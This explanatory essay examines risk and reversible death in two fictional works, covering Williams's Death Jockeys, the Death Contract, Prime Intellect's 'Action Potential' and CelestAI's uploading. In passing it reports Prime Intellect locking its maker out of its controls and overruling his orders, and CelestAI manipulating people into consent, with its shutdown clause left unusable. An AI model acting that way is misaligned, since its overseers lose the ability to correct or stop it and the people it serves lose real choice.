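# Lethal sport among people an AI will not let die: what fiction shows about risk that can be undone

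## The stories and the question they raise

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel by the American programmer Roger Williams, and *Friendship is Optimal*, fan fiction by a writer who goes by Iceman, are both about a wish-granting AI, a machine with near-total control of its world that gives people what they ask for within the rules its maker built in. In both stories the AI almost eliminates human death, but some people still seek danger. In Williams's novel they have made a competitive sport of it, in which players called Death Jockeys die violently and the AI restores them every time.

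An *undoable risk* is a danger whose worst outcome, usually death, the AI can and will reverse. A *final death* is one that nobody reverses. The *remaining stakes* are whatever a person can still lose when death is reversed, such as comfort, time, memory, rank or another person's regard.

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* contains extreme violence and sexual violence, and Williams's page for the novel has a warning about both.

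### Two AIs and what became of everyone

Williams sketched the plot in 1982, as a student, but got stuck because he had no ending. He wrote the book in 1994 and published it online in 2002, free to read, on a community website called Kuro5hin. The age of the idea shows in places. In *Technical Background*, an essay that accompanies the novel, Williams says his fictional machine was built around 1988 and explains that he kept the hardware he had imagined in 1982.

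Lawrence, the builder in the story, is a computer scientist who has spent years on a series of talking machines. A chip company gives him millions of processors that signal one another instantly through a quirk of quantum physics, and he uses them to build Prime Intellect. The machine works out that the same quirk lets it move and rearrange matter anywhere. That afternoon, a 106-year-old woman named Caroline Hubert is dying in a nearby hospital. Prime Intellect saves her, enlarges itself so that it can look after her properly, and learns from a medical encyclopaedia that what is wrong with her is mostly age, which will kill everybody else too. Later, in what Williams's novel calls the Change, it replaces the physical universe with a simulated one in which nobody can die. Much of the plot is set nearly six hundred years after the Change, when Caroline can have anything she wants but doesn't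 feel that her life means anything. By then she is "the undisputed queen of the Death Jockeys", according to loucura!, who reviewed *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* for the technology site Slashdot in 2003.

Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* came out a decade after Williams's story. TV Tropes dates it to late 2012, and Iceman told readers of the forum LessWrong that he had submitted the text to the fan-fiction site FIMFiction on 13 November and that it was up the next day. It appeared there in instalments.

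In this story, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio, Hofvarpnir, to make an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. To run the game she builds CelestAI, an AI modelled on the cartoon's Princess Celestia, with a single goal, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI learns to scan a human brain, which destroys the brain, and to run the scan as a pony in Equestria, the world of the game. It may scan only people who consent, but it is so good at getting consent that nearly everyone goes. The last holdout dies on Earth, and CelestAI turns the planet, and then one galaxy after another, into computing hardware to run Equestria. Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, though TV Tropes notes that readers sometimes miss the warning because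 Equestria looks so pleasant.

Neither maker can call off the arrangement. Prime Intellect shut Lawrence out of its controls on the night it saved Caroline, and in the centuries since, he has been able to look at its mind but not change it. In the fifth chapter of Hanna's story, CelestAI explains that it must obey a shutdown order from the chief executive of Hofvarpnir named Hanna, even if somebody forces her to give it. Hanna therefore uploads and becomes Princess Luna, which leaves no chief executive named Hanna to give the order.

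### The Three Laws as Williams uses them

Prime Intellect runs on the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made up for his robot stories. In Williams's second chapter one of Lawrence's earlier machines explains them to a reporter:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or through inaction allow a human being to come to harm.
2. It must obey humans, unless they tell it to harm another human.
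3. It must keep itself ready for action and protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

The plot depends mostly on the First Law's words about inaction. In a summary for Slashdot, loucura! reduced the law to a ban on harming humans, and a machine with only that ban could have let Caroline die. Lawrence wrote the law for a machine that he expected to do little more than talk, but as soon as Prime Intellect has the power to stop a death, letting it happen breaks the law.

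The Second Law is where the wishes come from: people give orders and the machine carries them out. Williams adds a pecking order, so that an owner's orders outrank a stranger's. Protection under the First Law has no such ranking. Asked whether it would save Lawrence, drowning half a mile out, or a convicted murderer at a quarter of a mile, the earlier machine picks the murderer, because it would be more likely to succeed. (It adds that it would also have to weigh the threat the murderer poses to others.)

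Williams also grades violations by severity. Causing a death directly is severity one, the highest grade. On the afternoon when Prime Intellect gets its powers, Lawrence thinks for some minutes, then dictates two new violations of severity two: altering a human being in any way without permission, and reading a person's mind to predict what they will do. He then tries to add a third, which would have barred Prime Intellect from using technology on anyone's surroundings without permission. Prime Intellect is already in Caroline's hospital room, so it rejects this one as a conflict with the First Law. The Change might never have happened if Lawrence had decided a few minutes sooner.

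The AIs in these stories protect people very well, but only those who fit their definition of human. Lawrence's definition excludes animals and aliens, and Prime Intellect has put hundreds of inhabited worlds into storage because their inhabitants might one day threaten people. CelestAI, which also works from a definition, takes in one alien species that fits it and uses others as raw material.

### Preventing, rescuing, restoring

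There are three points at which an AI can keep somebody from dying for good, and Prime Intellect acts at all of them.

The AI can remove the danger beforehand. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear on a screen beside Lawrence in public again, so that he has no reason to go on stage. Lawrence orders it to appear, and it says that it cannot. Later a general points a revolver at Lawrence and pulls the trigger, and the gun vanishes from his hand. The same afternoon Prime Intellect makes every nuclear weapon on the planet harmless. Prevention is the safest arrangement and also the most overbearing. Lawrence is frightened of going back on stage but willing to do it, and the machine overrules him.

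An AI can also let the danger arrive and step in at the last moment. Caroline's heart has already stopped, after a mistake with her medication, when Prime Intellect begins to pump it from a distance, restores its rhythm and clears the drug from her body. This kind of rescue doesn't prevent the emergency or much of what makes it unpleasant. The drug was a painkiller, so Caroline's pain comes back as the drug clears, and Prime Intellect doesn't notice.

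Or it can let the person die and undo the death. Lawrence tells Caroline that when she does something really outrageous, one of the machine's gauges drops to zero for a moment while it resurrects her. Equestria has a gentler version, in which "dying" means some pain and a trip to the hospital. (CelestAI does let some people die for good, if they ask and it is convinced that this would satisfy their values.)

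Dying can be a sport only if the AI restores people after they die. An AI that strictly prevented danger would keep everyone away from the cliff, and one that rescued people would catch them before they reached the bottom. Under the Death Contract, the Death Jockeys' agreement with Prime Intellect, the AI does not prevent danger or rescue them until the moment of death, but it still restores them afterward.

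### What the risk comes to

A little arithmetic shows what restoration does to a risk. Let *p* be the chance that a person dies in some venture, and *r* the chance that restoration works if they do. Let *D* be the loss in a final death, and *c* the expected cost that remains in any case: pain, fright, lost time and the rest of the remaining stakes. A final death needs two things to go wrong, the dying and then the restoring, so its probability is *p* times (1 − *r*), and

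expected loss = *p*(1 − *r*)*D* + *c*

Suppose a stunt kills half of those who try it, so *p* is 0.5. Let *D* be 1,000,000 and *c* be 50, in any unit. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Chance that restoration works (*r*) | Chance of final death | Loss from final death | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,050 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 25,000 | 25,050 |
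| 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If one restoration in ten thousand fails, the fear of dying for good and the fear of a bad afternoon should weigh the same. When *r* is 1, the first term is zero whether the stunt kills one person in a hundred or all of them, and only *c* is left. Because dying hurts, the deadlier stunt would probably still have a larger *c*.

*Friendship is Optimal* gives its own figures for *r* in uploading, where *p* is 1 because the scan always destroys the brain. CelestAI tells its first volunteers, all of them close to death, that they have a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and 129 accept. The fourteenth is the first whose mind comes through intact. After the fortieth, CelestAI puts the chance of success at 95 per cent, and 23 of the volunteers die in all. With *D* at 1,000,000 again, and leaving *c* aside, the expected loss at 5 per cent is 950,000.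 Uploading is still a good bet for somebody who will otherwise lose nearly the whole million within weeks. At 95 per cent the expected loss is 50,000, which should alarm a healthy person with decades ahead.

The Death Jockeys behave as if *r* were exactly 1, though it may not be. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, another essay that accompanies the novel, Williams doubts that even an AI on this scale could avoid all mistakes, since it would need perfect understanding and perfect control. Lawrence, who knows the machine better than anyone, tells Caroline that he has no idea whether it is stable. Small failure rates matter more to people who live for centuries, because the chance of surviving *n* deaths in a row is *r*ⁿ. Somebody who died every three weeks for six hundred years would die about ten thousand times. If *r* were 0.9999, the chance that all those restorations worked would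 be about 37 per cent.

### Is it still a danger, and is it worth facing?

Suppose, though, that *r* really is 1. If *c* is a fixed amount, such as a known amount of pain for a given stunt, it doesn't look much like a risk, because the person knows in advance what they will suffer. But *c* is an average, and individual outcomes can vary widely. Lawrence has retired to a small planet of his own, where would-be visitors must first get through an ordeal he calls the Task. Four or five people a day have accepted it for nearly two hundred years, or roughly 300,000 in all. Most fail within hours and lose an afternoon. Caroline spends 86 days preparing and another 186 at sea in a boat she built herself, so a bad mistake near the end would lose her most of a year's work. She can't die for good on that journey, but she doesn't know whether she will lose those months. It seems fair to call that danger,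 though of a smaller kind than people ordinarily mean.

It is harder to say whether such a danger is worth facing, and the formula doesn't help because it includes only losses. Before Caroline, eight people had completed the Task. Five of them were Death Jockeys who wanted to see if they could do it, and they congratulated Lawrence on an excellent puzzle and left.

Williams's essay on the Singularity contains two different explanations of what people like that might be after. One is that finishing a hard task changes the person who does it, which is why people enjoy even a Rubik's Cube. Williams had also sat in casinos with expert card counters who were bored even though they could win or lose tens of thousands of dollars in an hour, because they had mastered the game and knew they would come out ahead in the long run. On this account, people need something left to master, and they can still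 have that if they are always restored after dying. The other explanation comes from the novel's ending, where Lawrence and Caroline appear to have lost their immortality. They find another day of life worth working for because, Williams says, they can't be sure of getting it. If he is right, even a very difficult course can't make the sport worthwhile for a Death Jockey, who is sure of being restored.

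## How a protective AI comes to permit death as a sport

Prime Intellect, the AI that restores the Death Jockeys, permits their sport because of the Death Contract, although the First Law might be expected to rule it out. Caroline negotiated the contract with Prime Intellect after the Change, when people were already holding improvised contests. She knows that Prime Intellect dislikes the sport, if a computer can dislike anything, and that it stopped trying to reform her long ago.

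### From the request to the restoration

Williams shows a contract from start to finish in his first chapter. A 22-year-old challenger named Timothy has spent two years designing a deadly course, in a simulated world that belongs to him, and has been through it 23 times himself. Caroline asks Prime Intellect for a standard Death Contract of twelve hours. She feels a buzz, which means that it has heard her, and then a disconnection. On an ordinary day it is always listening for her next wish. Now it will stick to her last instruction, whatever else she tells it, until one of these things happens:

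- Caroline is about to die. The First Law takes over and Prime Intellect restores her.
- The twelve hours run out and she is still alive.
- Timothy, as the owner of the world, countermands the contract.

Caroline finds the course dull and badly made, so she uses one of its traps to die early. A moment later she is back at the start, uninjured, with a fading trace of pain in the leg she had broken. So dying is the one way a person can get out of a contract without anybody's help. But another of her hosts has set the rules of his world so that people stay conscious whatever happens to their bodies. Caroline therefore can't die to get out of her contract with him, which runs until a party later that day.

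Under a contract, Prime Intellect stops answering Caroline but keeps watching her, because otherwise it couldn't tell when she was about to die. She is also under a contract on Lawrence's planet, and when she asks whether the machine can hear her, Lawrence says that it can but won't respond. This matters a great deal in a world where people can get out of anything by wishing. Caroline wears handcuffs to one party as a costume, since no contract is in force and she could vaporise them with a thought, but under a contract they would hold her.

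### The order and the law against it

The First Law outranks the Second, which is why Prime Intellect could overrule Lawrence about going back on stage. It ought to have even more reason to refuse a request to be left alone with something lethal.

But Lawrence could have been shot dead on that stage, and at the time Prime Intellect had no way to bring him back. After the Change it can reverse a death, so when it obeys Caroline, she suffers pain and fright but doesn't die permanently. Lawrence says that few things affect the First Law any more. Because death is no longer final, the Second Law requires the machine to help people who want painful and lethal experiences. Lawrence mentions Death Jockeys alongside people who eat all the time and have Prime Intellect repair the damage so they can keep eating.

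Pain is still a harm. Prime Intellect seems to tolerate it because the person has asked for it, and that reason weakens as soon as she changes her mind. Once she is suffering and tells it to make the suffering stop, the ban on harm and her latest order are both reasons to stop it. But she gave an earlier order, while calm, to ignore this one. The ranking that Williams adds to the Second Law doesn't settle which order to follow, because it ranks different people, not one person's earlier and later wishes.

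### The Action Potential

Prime Intellect settles the matter with a number. Williams calls it the Action Potential, and the machine keeps one for each of the Three Laws:

Action Potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

"Impact" here amounts to damage, as measured by the relevant law. When the number falls below 1, acting does less damage than not acting, so Prime Intellect must act. When a Death Jockey would otherwise die for good, the First Law's number drops to zero, because restoring her does almost no damage and leaving her dead would do an enormous amount. Most situations give very large or very small numbers, which Prime Intellect handles easily.

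A person who begs to be let out of a Death Contract is a difficult case for the AI. It has to consider breaking the contract and releasing her. Lawrence tells Caroline that this number has had three values over the centuries.

| Kind of contract | Action Potential | What Prime Intellect does when the person begs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, at first | 1.12 | Leaves her there |
| Open-ended, after what happened to AnneMarie | 0.99 | Has to release her |
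| With a compulsory time limit | 1.06 | Leaves her there until the contract ends |

Suppose that ignoring her does 100 units of damage. Breaking the contract would then do 112 units in the first case, 99 in the second and 106 in the third. The drop from 112 to 99 is small, but it makes breaking the contract less damaging than ignoring her, so an open-ended contract is worthless because anyone could get out by asking. In the third case the contract works again. The person in pain can't tell the third case from the first, since she gets no answer in either. But the margin has halved, from 12 units to 6, and Lawrence points out that if the machine thought even slightly worse of Caroline's hobby, the hobby might not exist.

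The Action Potential is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much is at stake. Damage of 106 against 100 gives 1.06, and so does damage of 106 million against 100 million. Lawrence once tricked Prime Intellect into displaying the Action Potential for showing him its rewritten code. It was 1.065, almost the same as for a Death Contract, though he says the values behind it were "all in the stratosphere". So a person in agony could have the same number as one who is merely fed up, if Prime Intellect also judged it more serious to break the first person's contract.

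It is unclear how the machine measures this damage. In *Technical Background*, Williams doubts that the makers of a real AI would understand it well enough to build in anything like these numbers, and he admits that the unrealistic parts of his AI are there for the plot. The decimals are probably best read as his way of showing how close the decision is.

Being that close to 1 is also dangerous for the machine, because acting can change the number. Imagine that Prime Intellect releases a Death Jockey at 0.99. She calms down, sees that it has ruined her exhibition and is furious, and the number climbs back over 1. Prime Intellect should now have left her where she was. If it puts her back, she begs again. Lawrence worries about endless loops of roughly this kind. Prime Intellect runs as billions of copies, and he understands that copies do crash from time to time, particularly when the Death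 Jockeys are acting up, and that other copies restart them. (A conflict over a much bigger question eventually brings down the whole machine.)

### AnneMarie and the time limit

Caroline used the contract with no time limit to take revenge on AnneMarie Davis, an enemy from before the Change, and drove her insane. AnneMarie ended up permanently absorbed in stimulating the pleasure centres of her own brain.

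Lawrence's rule against reading minds prohibits Prime Intellect from working out for itself what a given brain cell does. But it will stimulate a cell if someone names it and asks, because the person has specified a physical act from outside. People who do this for long enough find the cells that produce pleasure. They then have them all stimulated as strongly as possible and never do anything else.

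Prime Intellect worries about whether such a person is still human, because it has no fixed test. It knows that people start out in human bodies, but since the Change many have turned themselves into animals or given up bodies altogether. Lawrence thinks the trait they still share, from the machine's point of view, is that they keep wanting things and asking for them. AnneMarie has stopped doing this, and Caroline says that someone in that state isn't human. Prime Intellect thinks she is, but it has doubts. If she isn't, it has allowed a person to die in a way that it never counted as death. That possibility was enough to lower the contract from 1.12 to 0.99. Williams agrees with Caroline in his essay on the Singularity, where he argues that the story implies these people no longer exist, even though the machine is still running them.

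The time limit guarantees that Prime Intellect will start answering again. According to Lawrence, it made the machine confident that the same thing wouldn't happen again, or at least not so rapidly and directly. This is a modest improvement, because the limit only stops a contract from leading straight to AnneMarie's condition. Anyone can still ask for the same stimulation without a contract, as easily as before, and a good many people have.

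Lawrence doesn't have to set a limit on a contract. When Caroline notices this, he explains that Prime Intellect lets him do things other people can't. She therefore spent her months of boatbuilding and rowing on his planet under an open-ended contract that nobody else could have offered her.

### The fifty-six hours

Prime Intellect set a much stricter limit after a death that it nearly failed to reverse. Caroline had been through most of the usual violent deaths and wanted something worse, so she chose a fatal infection of the nervous system, declared an exhibition, and made sure she couldn't stop it early. She began to feel ill on the tenth day and was soon really afraid, for the first time in years. Then, with no gap she could notice, she was standing outside the place where she had been lying, looking down at her own dead body.

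This shouldn't have been possible, because Prime Intellect is not allowed to keep two copies of anyone. It told her that the infection had run its course. The damage had spread beyond her nerve cells to the structures that made her conscious and able to remember. Prime Intellect had needed 56 hours to realise that it couldn't repair her, and then to go back and put her together another way. Williams counts her as not having existed during that time. She is the only one of the trillions of people in his simulated world who has ever been dead.

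A backup, a stored copy of a person's mind from which the person can be restored, would have made this easy, but the rule against second copies prohibited it. However, Prime Intellect does make temporary copies of parts of people during its ordinary calculations, and it overwrites them when it needs the space. It found the parts it needed among records already marked for erasure, and luckily all the data was still there. It told Caroline that there had been a small chance of failure and that it had been negligent.

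Caroline was mostly annoyed that she couldn't remember the end of her unique death. A healthy brain can't hold a coherent memory of what the damaged one went through, so Prime Intellect offered her a detailed recording instead.

The problem seems to have been that Prime Intellect ends the contract only when a person is about to die. That is soon enough if the person is still there to save, but in this case the infection destroyed what made her a person before Prime Intellect stepped in. It now says it will end any experience that threatens the same kind of damage, regardless of the contract. AnneMarie's case led to a time limit, but this rule was not open to negotiation.

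Some invented figures show why a narrow margin leaves so little room for final death. Keep the 106 units of damage for breaking a contract and the 100 for leaving somebody in pain, let a final death count as 1,000,000, and let *q* be the chance that restoration fails. (This puts the harms under both laws into one sum, whereas the novel keeps a separate number for each.) Then

Action Potential = 106 ÷ (100 + 1,000,000*q*)

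The result drops below 1 when *q* exceeds six in a million. If one restoration in ten thousand failed, the result would be 0.53, and Prime Intellect would have to step in even if the Death Jockey told it to go away.

So Prime Intellect permits only the deaths it is sure it can undo. The one time Caroline nearly died for good still impresses people centuries later, partly because nobody is allowed to repeat it. But Prime Intellect could be wrong about what it can undo. It was presumably sure on the tenth day of her infection too, or it would have stopped her. Its ban covers one kind of damage that it has already seen, and an inventive Death Jockey might find another.

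### Whether the earlier promise should bind

Even where restoration is certain, Prime Intellect ignores people who are begging it for help. Whether it should is an old problem. Philosophers and lawyers call an advance agreement to override a person's later wishes a Ulysses contract, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go, and when he begs, they obey that earlier order. In psychiatry, a person with bipolar disorder might agree while well that doctors should treat them during a later episode even if they refuse at the time.

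The case for the Death Contract starts from the fact that Caroline knew she would probably beg for an ordeal to stop, and arranged beforehand for Prime Intellect to ignore her. If begging worked, she could never see an ordeal through, because few people in terrible pain would hold out when a word would end it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about self-command in the 1980s, discussed a scene from a film of *Moby-Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith sears the stump of his leg. Ahab pleads with them to stop. Hardly anybody watching thinks they should, so a plea made in pain can't always settle what somebody wants.

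Caroline also endorses the contract afterwards. Within minutes of one of her worst deaths, she is joking with the host and telling him that he has outdone himself, and she keeps coming back. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman who will inherit land signs a document that gives it to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he makes the document revocable only with his wife's consent, and has her promise to refuse even if he later asks for it. In middle age he asks. Parfit thought that she might feel bound to the young man, who is no longer there to release her. Caroline's change of mind lasts only some hours before she returns to the views she held when she signed and is pleased with the result, so she favours the contract nearly all the time.

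That argument is weaker than it seems, because people easily approve of pain once it has stopped. It also relies on accounts from the people who return, and AnneMarie is in no state to say whether she was glad that she signed.

A bigger difficulty is that Ulysses and Ahab both need protecting. Ulysses will die if the crew unties him, and Ahab may die if the blacksmith stops, but Caroline loses only an exhibition if Prime Intellect releases her. The psychiatric contract also protects the patient, and it rests on the idea that the illness distorts the later refusal. Severe pain can distort judgement too, but people in pain also learn what they agreed to, so a first-timer who begs for release may understand the contract better than when she signed it. This matters much less for Caroline, who spent years before the Change dying in a nursing home while a nurse stole her painkillers, and who has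 died a great many times since. It matters a lot for the young people who admire Timothy, who left his parents' control at 14 and has spent most of his time at the sport since.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. He also doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should leave people with no freedom at all to withdraw. An open-ended contract is much closer to slavery than a twelve-hour one, especially in a world where nobody is allowed to die. Prime Intellect eventually forbade open-ended contracts, for its own reasons.

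Ulysses's crew want him to get home, but under a Death Contract the only other person who can call a halt is the host, who may be enjoying himself. In one exhibition, the host makes sure that Caroline can't speak. Prime Intellect can't make up for this by judging whether she means her pleas, because it isn't allowed to look into her mind and she sometimes screams because the host would like her to.

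Prime Intellect could rescue a player who changes her mind, so it needs a reason not to, and its only reason is that she asked it not to. A defender of the contract could answer that ordinary sports have points of no return too, since a skydiver who changes her mind after leaving the plane still falls. But nobody can put the skydiver back in the plane, so nobody wrongs her by letting her fall. A player's earlier request seems a good enough reason if she is a veteran who signs for twelve hours. It seems weak for a beginner, and it isn't good enough for anybody who signs with no time limit.

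An obvious repair would be a stop signal, agreed beforehand, that Prime Intellect always obeys. Caroline would hate it, because a way out would spoil every minute she spent not using it. She tells Timothy that real death meant pain and the unknown, with no idea that a machine was going to put her back in a healthy body, and she despises him for calling the sport a game. She could keep signing contracts without a signal, but Prime Intellect could require one from anyone signing for the first time, just as it already requires a time limit from everyone except Lawrence.

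## What can still be lost when death is reversed

A Death Jockey who signs a twelve-hour contract will be alive at the end of it, so she can only risk things other than her life. She can still lose things such as her comfort, time and memory, which Prime Intellect can usually give back. She can also lose things that depend on what other people think of her or will agree to, and Prime Intellect can do much less about those.

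### Pain, time and memory

When Caroline began dying regularly, soon after the Change, she found that pleasure and pain were both still real. Williams writes that the pleasure sometimes didn't come but the pain always did, and that was enough for her. Pain is an odd stake for her because she wants some of it, though she can still suffer more than she wanted. A mountaineer would be delighted to reach the summit without frostbite, but Caroline would feel cheated by a painless death.

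An immortal can't run out of time, so losing some of it matters less than it seems to. Caroline knows this when she starts planning a journey that may take her years. If she loses a year, she still has as many ahead of her as before, but she can lose the work she put into it. Timothy lost the showing he had spent two years preparing when Caroline used one of his traps to get out of his course early. She lost only a few minutes. He can build a better course, but he can't repeat their first meeting, which his friends watched.

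Caroline loses her memory of how her most famous death ended, and Prime Intellect can offer her only a recording. At a party centuries later, she finds guests watching a replay, so they have seen more of that death than she remembers. Her journey to Lawrence weakens her memory more gradually. After half a year alone at sea, she can hardly speak, and when he greets her by name, she needs a moment to recognise it as hers. She recovers after a meal and some rest.

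AnneMarie has not recovered. She is still alive, so Prime Intellect has no death to reverse. Lawrence's rule against altering people without their permission probably prevents it from helping her, since she wants only more of the same stimulation. Prime Intellect guards against death more carefully than any other loss, but AnneMarie, who never dies, has the worst fate of anyone under its care, at least in Caroline's view.

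### The body and its skills

A Death Jockey doesn't lose any strength or skill by dying, because she comes back as fit as she was at the start. Caroline loses hers in another way, by letting her body age naturally until it looks nearly forty and then having Prime Intellect return it to about sixteen. She has done this dozens of times. Each time she loses her tattoos, which cover four-fifths of her skin, and her friend Fred cuts new ones by hand. Prime Intellect could instantly give her any picture she liked, but it wouldn't be uniquely hers.

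She thinks of her abilities in the same way. She learned by practice to type, speak fluent German and swim long distances, though nobody needs to do these things any more. She would presumably get worse at them if she stopped, but she would have forever to get better again.

Fred has tried to make damage last. In his personal space, Prime Intellect lets injuries heal only as fast as they would have before the Change, and some never heal. But Fred set this rule and can drop it whenever he likes.

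### What other people can refuse

Prime Intellect will do almost anything for any of the fourteen trillion people in the simulated world, but if a request affects someone else, that person has to agree. After one exhibition, the host, Palmer, wants to keep Caroline's tattooed skin as a trophy. Prime Intellect leaves the decision to her because the skin was a grown part of her body. She refuses, telling Palmer that they aren't that close.

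Hosts have to win people's attention too. A party costs nothing to give, but everyone can have unlimited food and drink at home, so a host needs another attraction, such as famous guests or a Death exhibition. Half a million people came to a party that Lawrence gave ten years after the Change. Another host, Raven, was awaiting execution for murder when the Change came, and she gives a party every year for people who killed somebody while death was still final. About seven hundred thousand people are known to qualify, and over four thousand come to the party in the novel. Nobody else can qualify, because killing is no longer possible. Raven made an exception for Caroline, who had come closer than anyone else since the Change to killing someone, in her case herself.

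A host with no friends could ask Prime Intellect for a simulated crowd, and it would probably be convincing. He couldn't ask it to make real people admire him, because that would mean altering them without their permission. For the same reason, a humiliation can be harder to undo than a death. Caroline can have her own body mended after she dies, but Timothy has no right to have his failure erased from the memories of everyone who watched it.

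### The Death Jockey circuit

Caroline hates almost everything formal about life after the Change, yet she helped turn the early improvised contests into an organised circuit. Prime Intellect can list each player's rating, recorded deaths, and how many of those deaths were exhibitions. On the day the novel opens, Caroline has four challengers. One has three recorded deaths and no rating. The others have 40, 87 and 116 deaths, with ratings of 6, 7 and 9 respectively.

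Timothy has died 116 times in the eight years since he left his parents' control, or about once every twenty-five days, and 103 of those deaths were exhibitions. Players rate one another on inventiveness, daring and much else. The number of exhibitions doesn't seem to settle the rating, since the player with a 7 has had only four. Caroline picks Timothy because his 9 over so many exhibitions suggests that he has done something noteworthy, and she tells the others to come back with more experience.

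Exhibitions also belong to classes. The Authentic class, which Timothy has entered 37 times, is for deaths that could have happened before the Change. Williams doesn't define the Pain, Adventure and Imagination classes, though their names suggest what they cover. The guests at Raven's party are debating whether to split the Crime class into Victims and Executions.

Rank stays scarce even though Prime Intellect can give everyone a planet, because a player who moves up the table pushes somebody else down. Economists call goods like rank positional goods. Players can't get a higher rating by asking Prime Intellect for one, because ratings depend on the judgement of other players. The pain probably helps to keep the ratings reliable, since nobody can rise without going through it.

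Caroline also has to defend her rank on the circuit. If she stopped working at it, she would disappear into a growing crowd of contenders. Her other two distinctions are safe. She will always be the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, now that nobody ahead of her can die, and Prime Intellect won't let anybody repeat her infection. Her rank matters most to her, perhaps because she can lose it, though Williams gives another reason, which is that she sees her age as an accident, the infection as a single clever idea, and her rank as a real accomplishment. That fits the essay on the Singularity, where Williams says that people who keep chasing money after they are rich care less about the final number than about having accomplished something.

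*Suffering is what makes it special*, a forum post that is probably not entirely serious, proposes a different kind of scarcity. It argues that once people have everything material, they will pay one another in status, and above all in suffering. Handmade work, on this view, will be worth more because somebody took the trouble to make it. The post mentions *A Casino Odyssey in Cyberspace*, Williams's short story set in the same universe as the novel. The casino's currency buys the suffering of another real person, the one thing people can't simply ask Prime Intellect for.

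This only partly fits the circuit. Death Jockeys offer up their suffering all the time, and by 22 Timothy has suffered plenty without interesting Caroline. He can't so easily get the approval of someone whose opinion counts.

### "Just a game"

After Caroline cuts his exhibition short, Timothy demands to know why. She says he entered it in the wrong class. The cave isn't like any real cave and the main trap is science fiction, so he should try Pain, Adventure or Imagination instead. He protests that the trap is physically possible and that he was trying for an artistic balance. She replies that nobody with human feelings has time to appreciate art in a situation like that. "Why not?" he asks. "It's just a game." "That is exactly the problem," Caroline says, and leaves.

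She makes several complaints. The one about the cave concerns the rules, and Timothy could fix it with better research. Her remark about art is more serious, because she thinks dying should take up a person's whole attention. But she cares most about the unknown, which she faced for years in the nursing home. Timothy has never faced anything like that. He was born into a world where nobody dies for good, and he had been through this course so often that it can't even have surprised him.

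Caroline's own deaths meet some of these demands. Palmer is a military history enthusiast, and she trusts him to get a vehicle right, down to the serial number of its motor, though he alters the German language so that she can't understand her captors. By the end of his exhibition she can think of nothing but the pain. But she knows throughout that she will come back. She no longer has any reason to fear death, so Fred has to raise her adrenaline artificially to make her afraid.

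Her infection comes closest to what she asks of Timothy, because she was afraid and might not have come back. But her fear seems to have been about how much worse the illness could get. She learned only afterwards, from Prime Intellect, that it had not been certain of restoring her, whereas in the nursing home she knew that she risked final death.

Timothy could therefore have asked her why her own deaths were any better. She chose him by looking at his score, and after Palmer's exhibition she jokes that the last part was an anticlimax, which is the way a player talks about a game. She could reply that she knows this and hates it. Williams says she keeps Prime Intellect at a distance because she doesn't want to forget that it is only a computer. The Authentic class may also help her remember what dying used to be. Timothy has no such memory, and he is quite happy with the game.

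That seems the fairest reading of the quarrel, but it doesn't justify the sport. On this reading, an Authentic death is something like a battle re-enactment, which can be accurate in every detail even though everybody knows who will win.

### Lawrence's Task

Nobody knows who will win on Lawrence's planet, although the odds are heavily in his favour. He built the planet to keep visitors away. They arrive naked and alone at one pole, where they read on stone tablets that Lawrence is at the other pole and that it is his "sincere hope that you fail".

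The first danger Williams describes is the sun, which is enormous, rises with little warning, and would set a person's hair on fire within minutes. Caroline survives her first sunrise by sprinting to a gap between two boulders, but she is badly burned. Then she notices that she is hungry. Prime Intellect keeps most people elsewhere alive without food, but it no longer does this for her, and nothing grows on the island.

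Her only hope is a crashed spaceship about a kilometre out to sea. The sun rises again when she is halfway there, so she swims underwater, coming up only to breathe, until it sets. The ship is completely dark inside. She finds a ladder in a lift shaft and works out that the shaft is about seventy metres high by clapping and timing the echoes against her heartbeat. She climbs far up the ladder and sees a light at the end of a corridor. She tests the floor as she goes and finds a wide gap, which Lawrence put there to catch anyone who rushes towards the light. She jumps it with a few centimetres to spare and turns on the emergency power.

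A visitor who gets this far is supposed to repair the ship's computer and fly to the other pole. Williams writes that between 290,000 and 365,000 people have accepted the Task, and he gives the number who completed each stage.

| Stage | Number who managed it | Rough share of everyone who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Turned on the ship's power | About 200 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Repaired the computer | Fewer than 40 | 1 in 8,000 at most |
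| Flew to Lawrence | 8 | 1 in 40,000 |

Most people fail in the early stages. The sun kills them within hours, and very few are fit enough for the swim. Presumably they could have asked Prime Intellect for stronger bodies before they set out, but they would have had to know what was coming, and they still wouldn't have known how to swim. Somebody who has turned on the power has about a 1 in 25 chance of reaching Lawrence, even though the ship tends to crash just after take-off unless the pilot has dealt with several hidden faults.

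Odds of 1 in 40,000 are less daunting for an immortal than they sound. If Lawrence allowed repeat attempts and success were pure luck, someone who tried once a day would have an even chance of getting through within about 76 years. But success also depends on skill, so a visitor who can't swim will fail every time, while one who learns to swim has much better odds than average.

Caroline refuses to fly because she recognises the computer's simple circuit boards as the kind Prime Intellect first ran on, and starting the computer would feel like approving of Prime Intellect. Instead she builds an outrigger canoe nearly twenty metres long from empty metal cylinders she finds on the ship, and loads it with two years' food. As she sails away, she works out the planet's size from how much of the ship and the island's central plateau she can still see. The other pole is about six thousand kilometres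 off, which would make the planet slightly bigger than the Moon.

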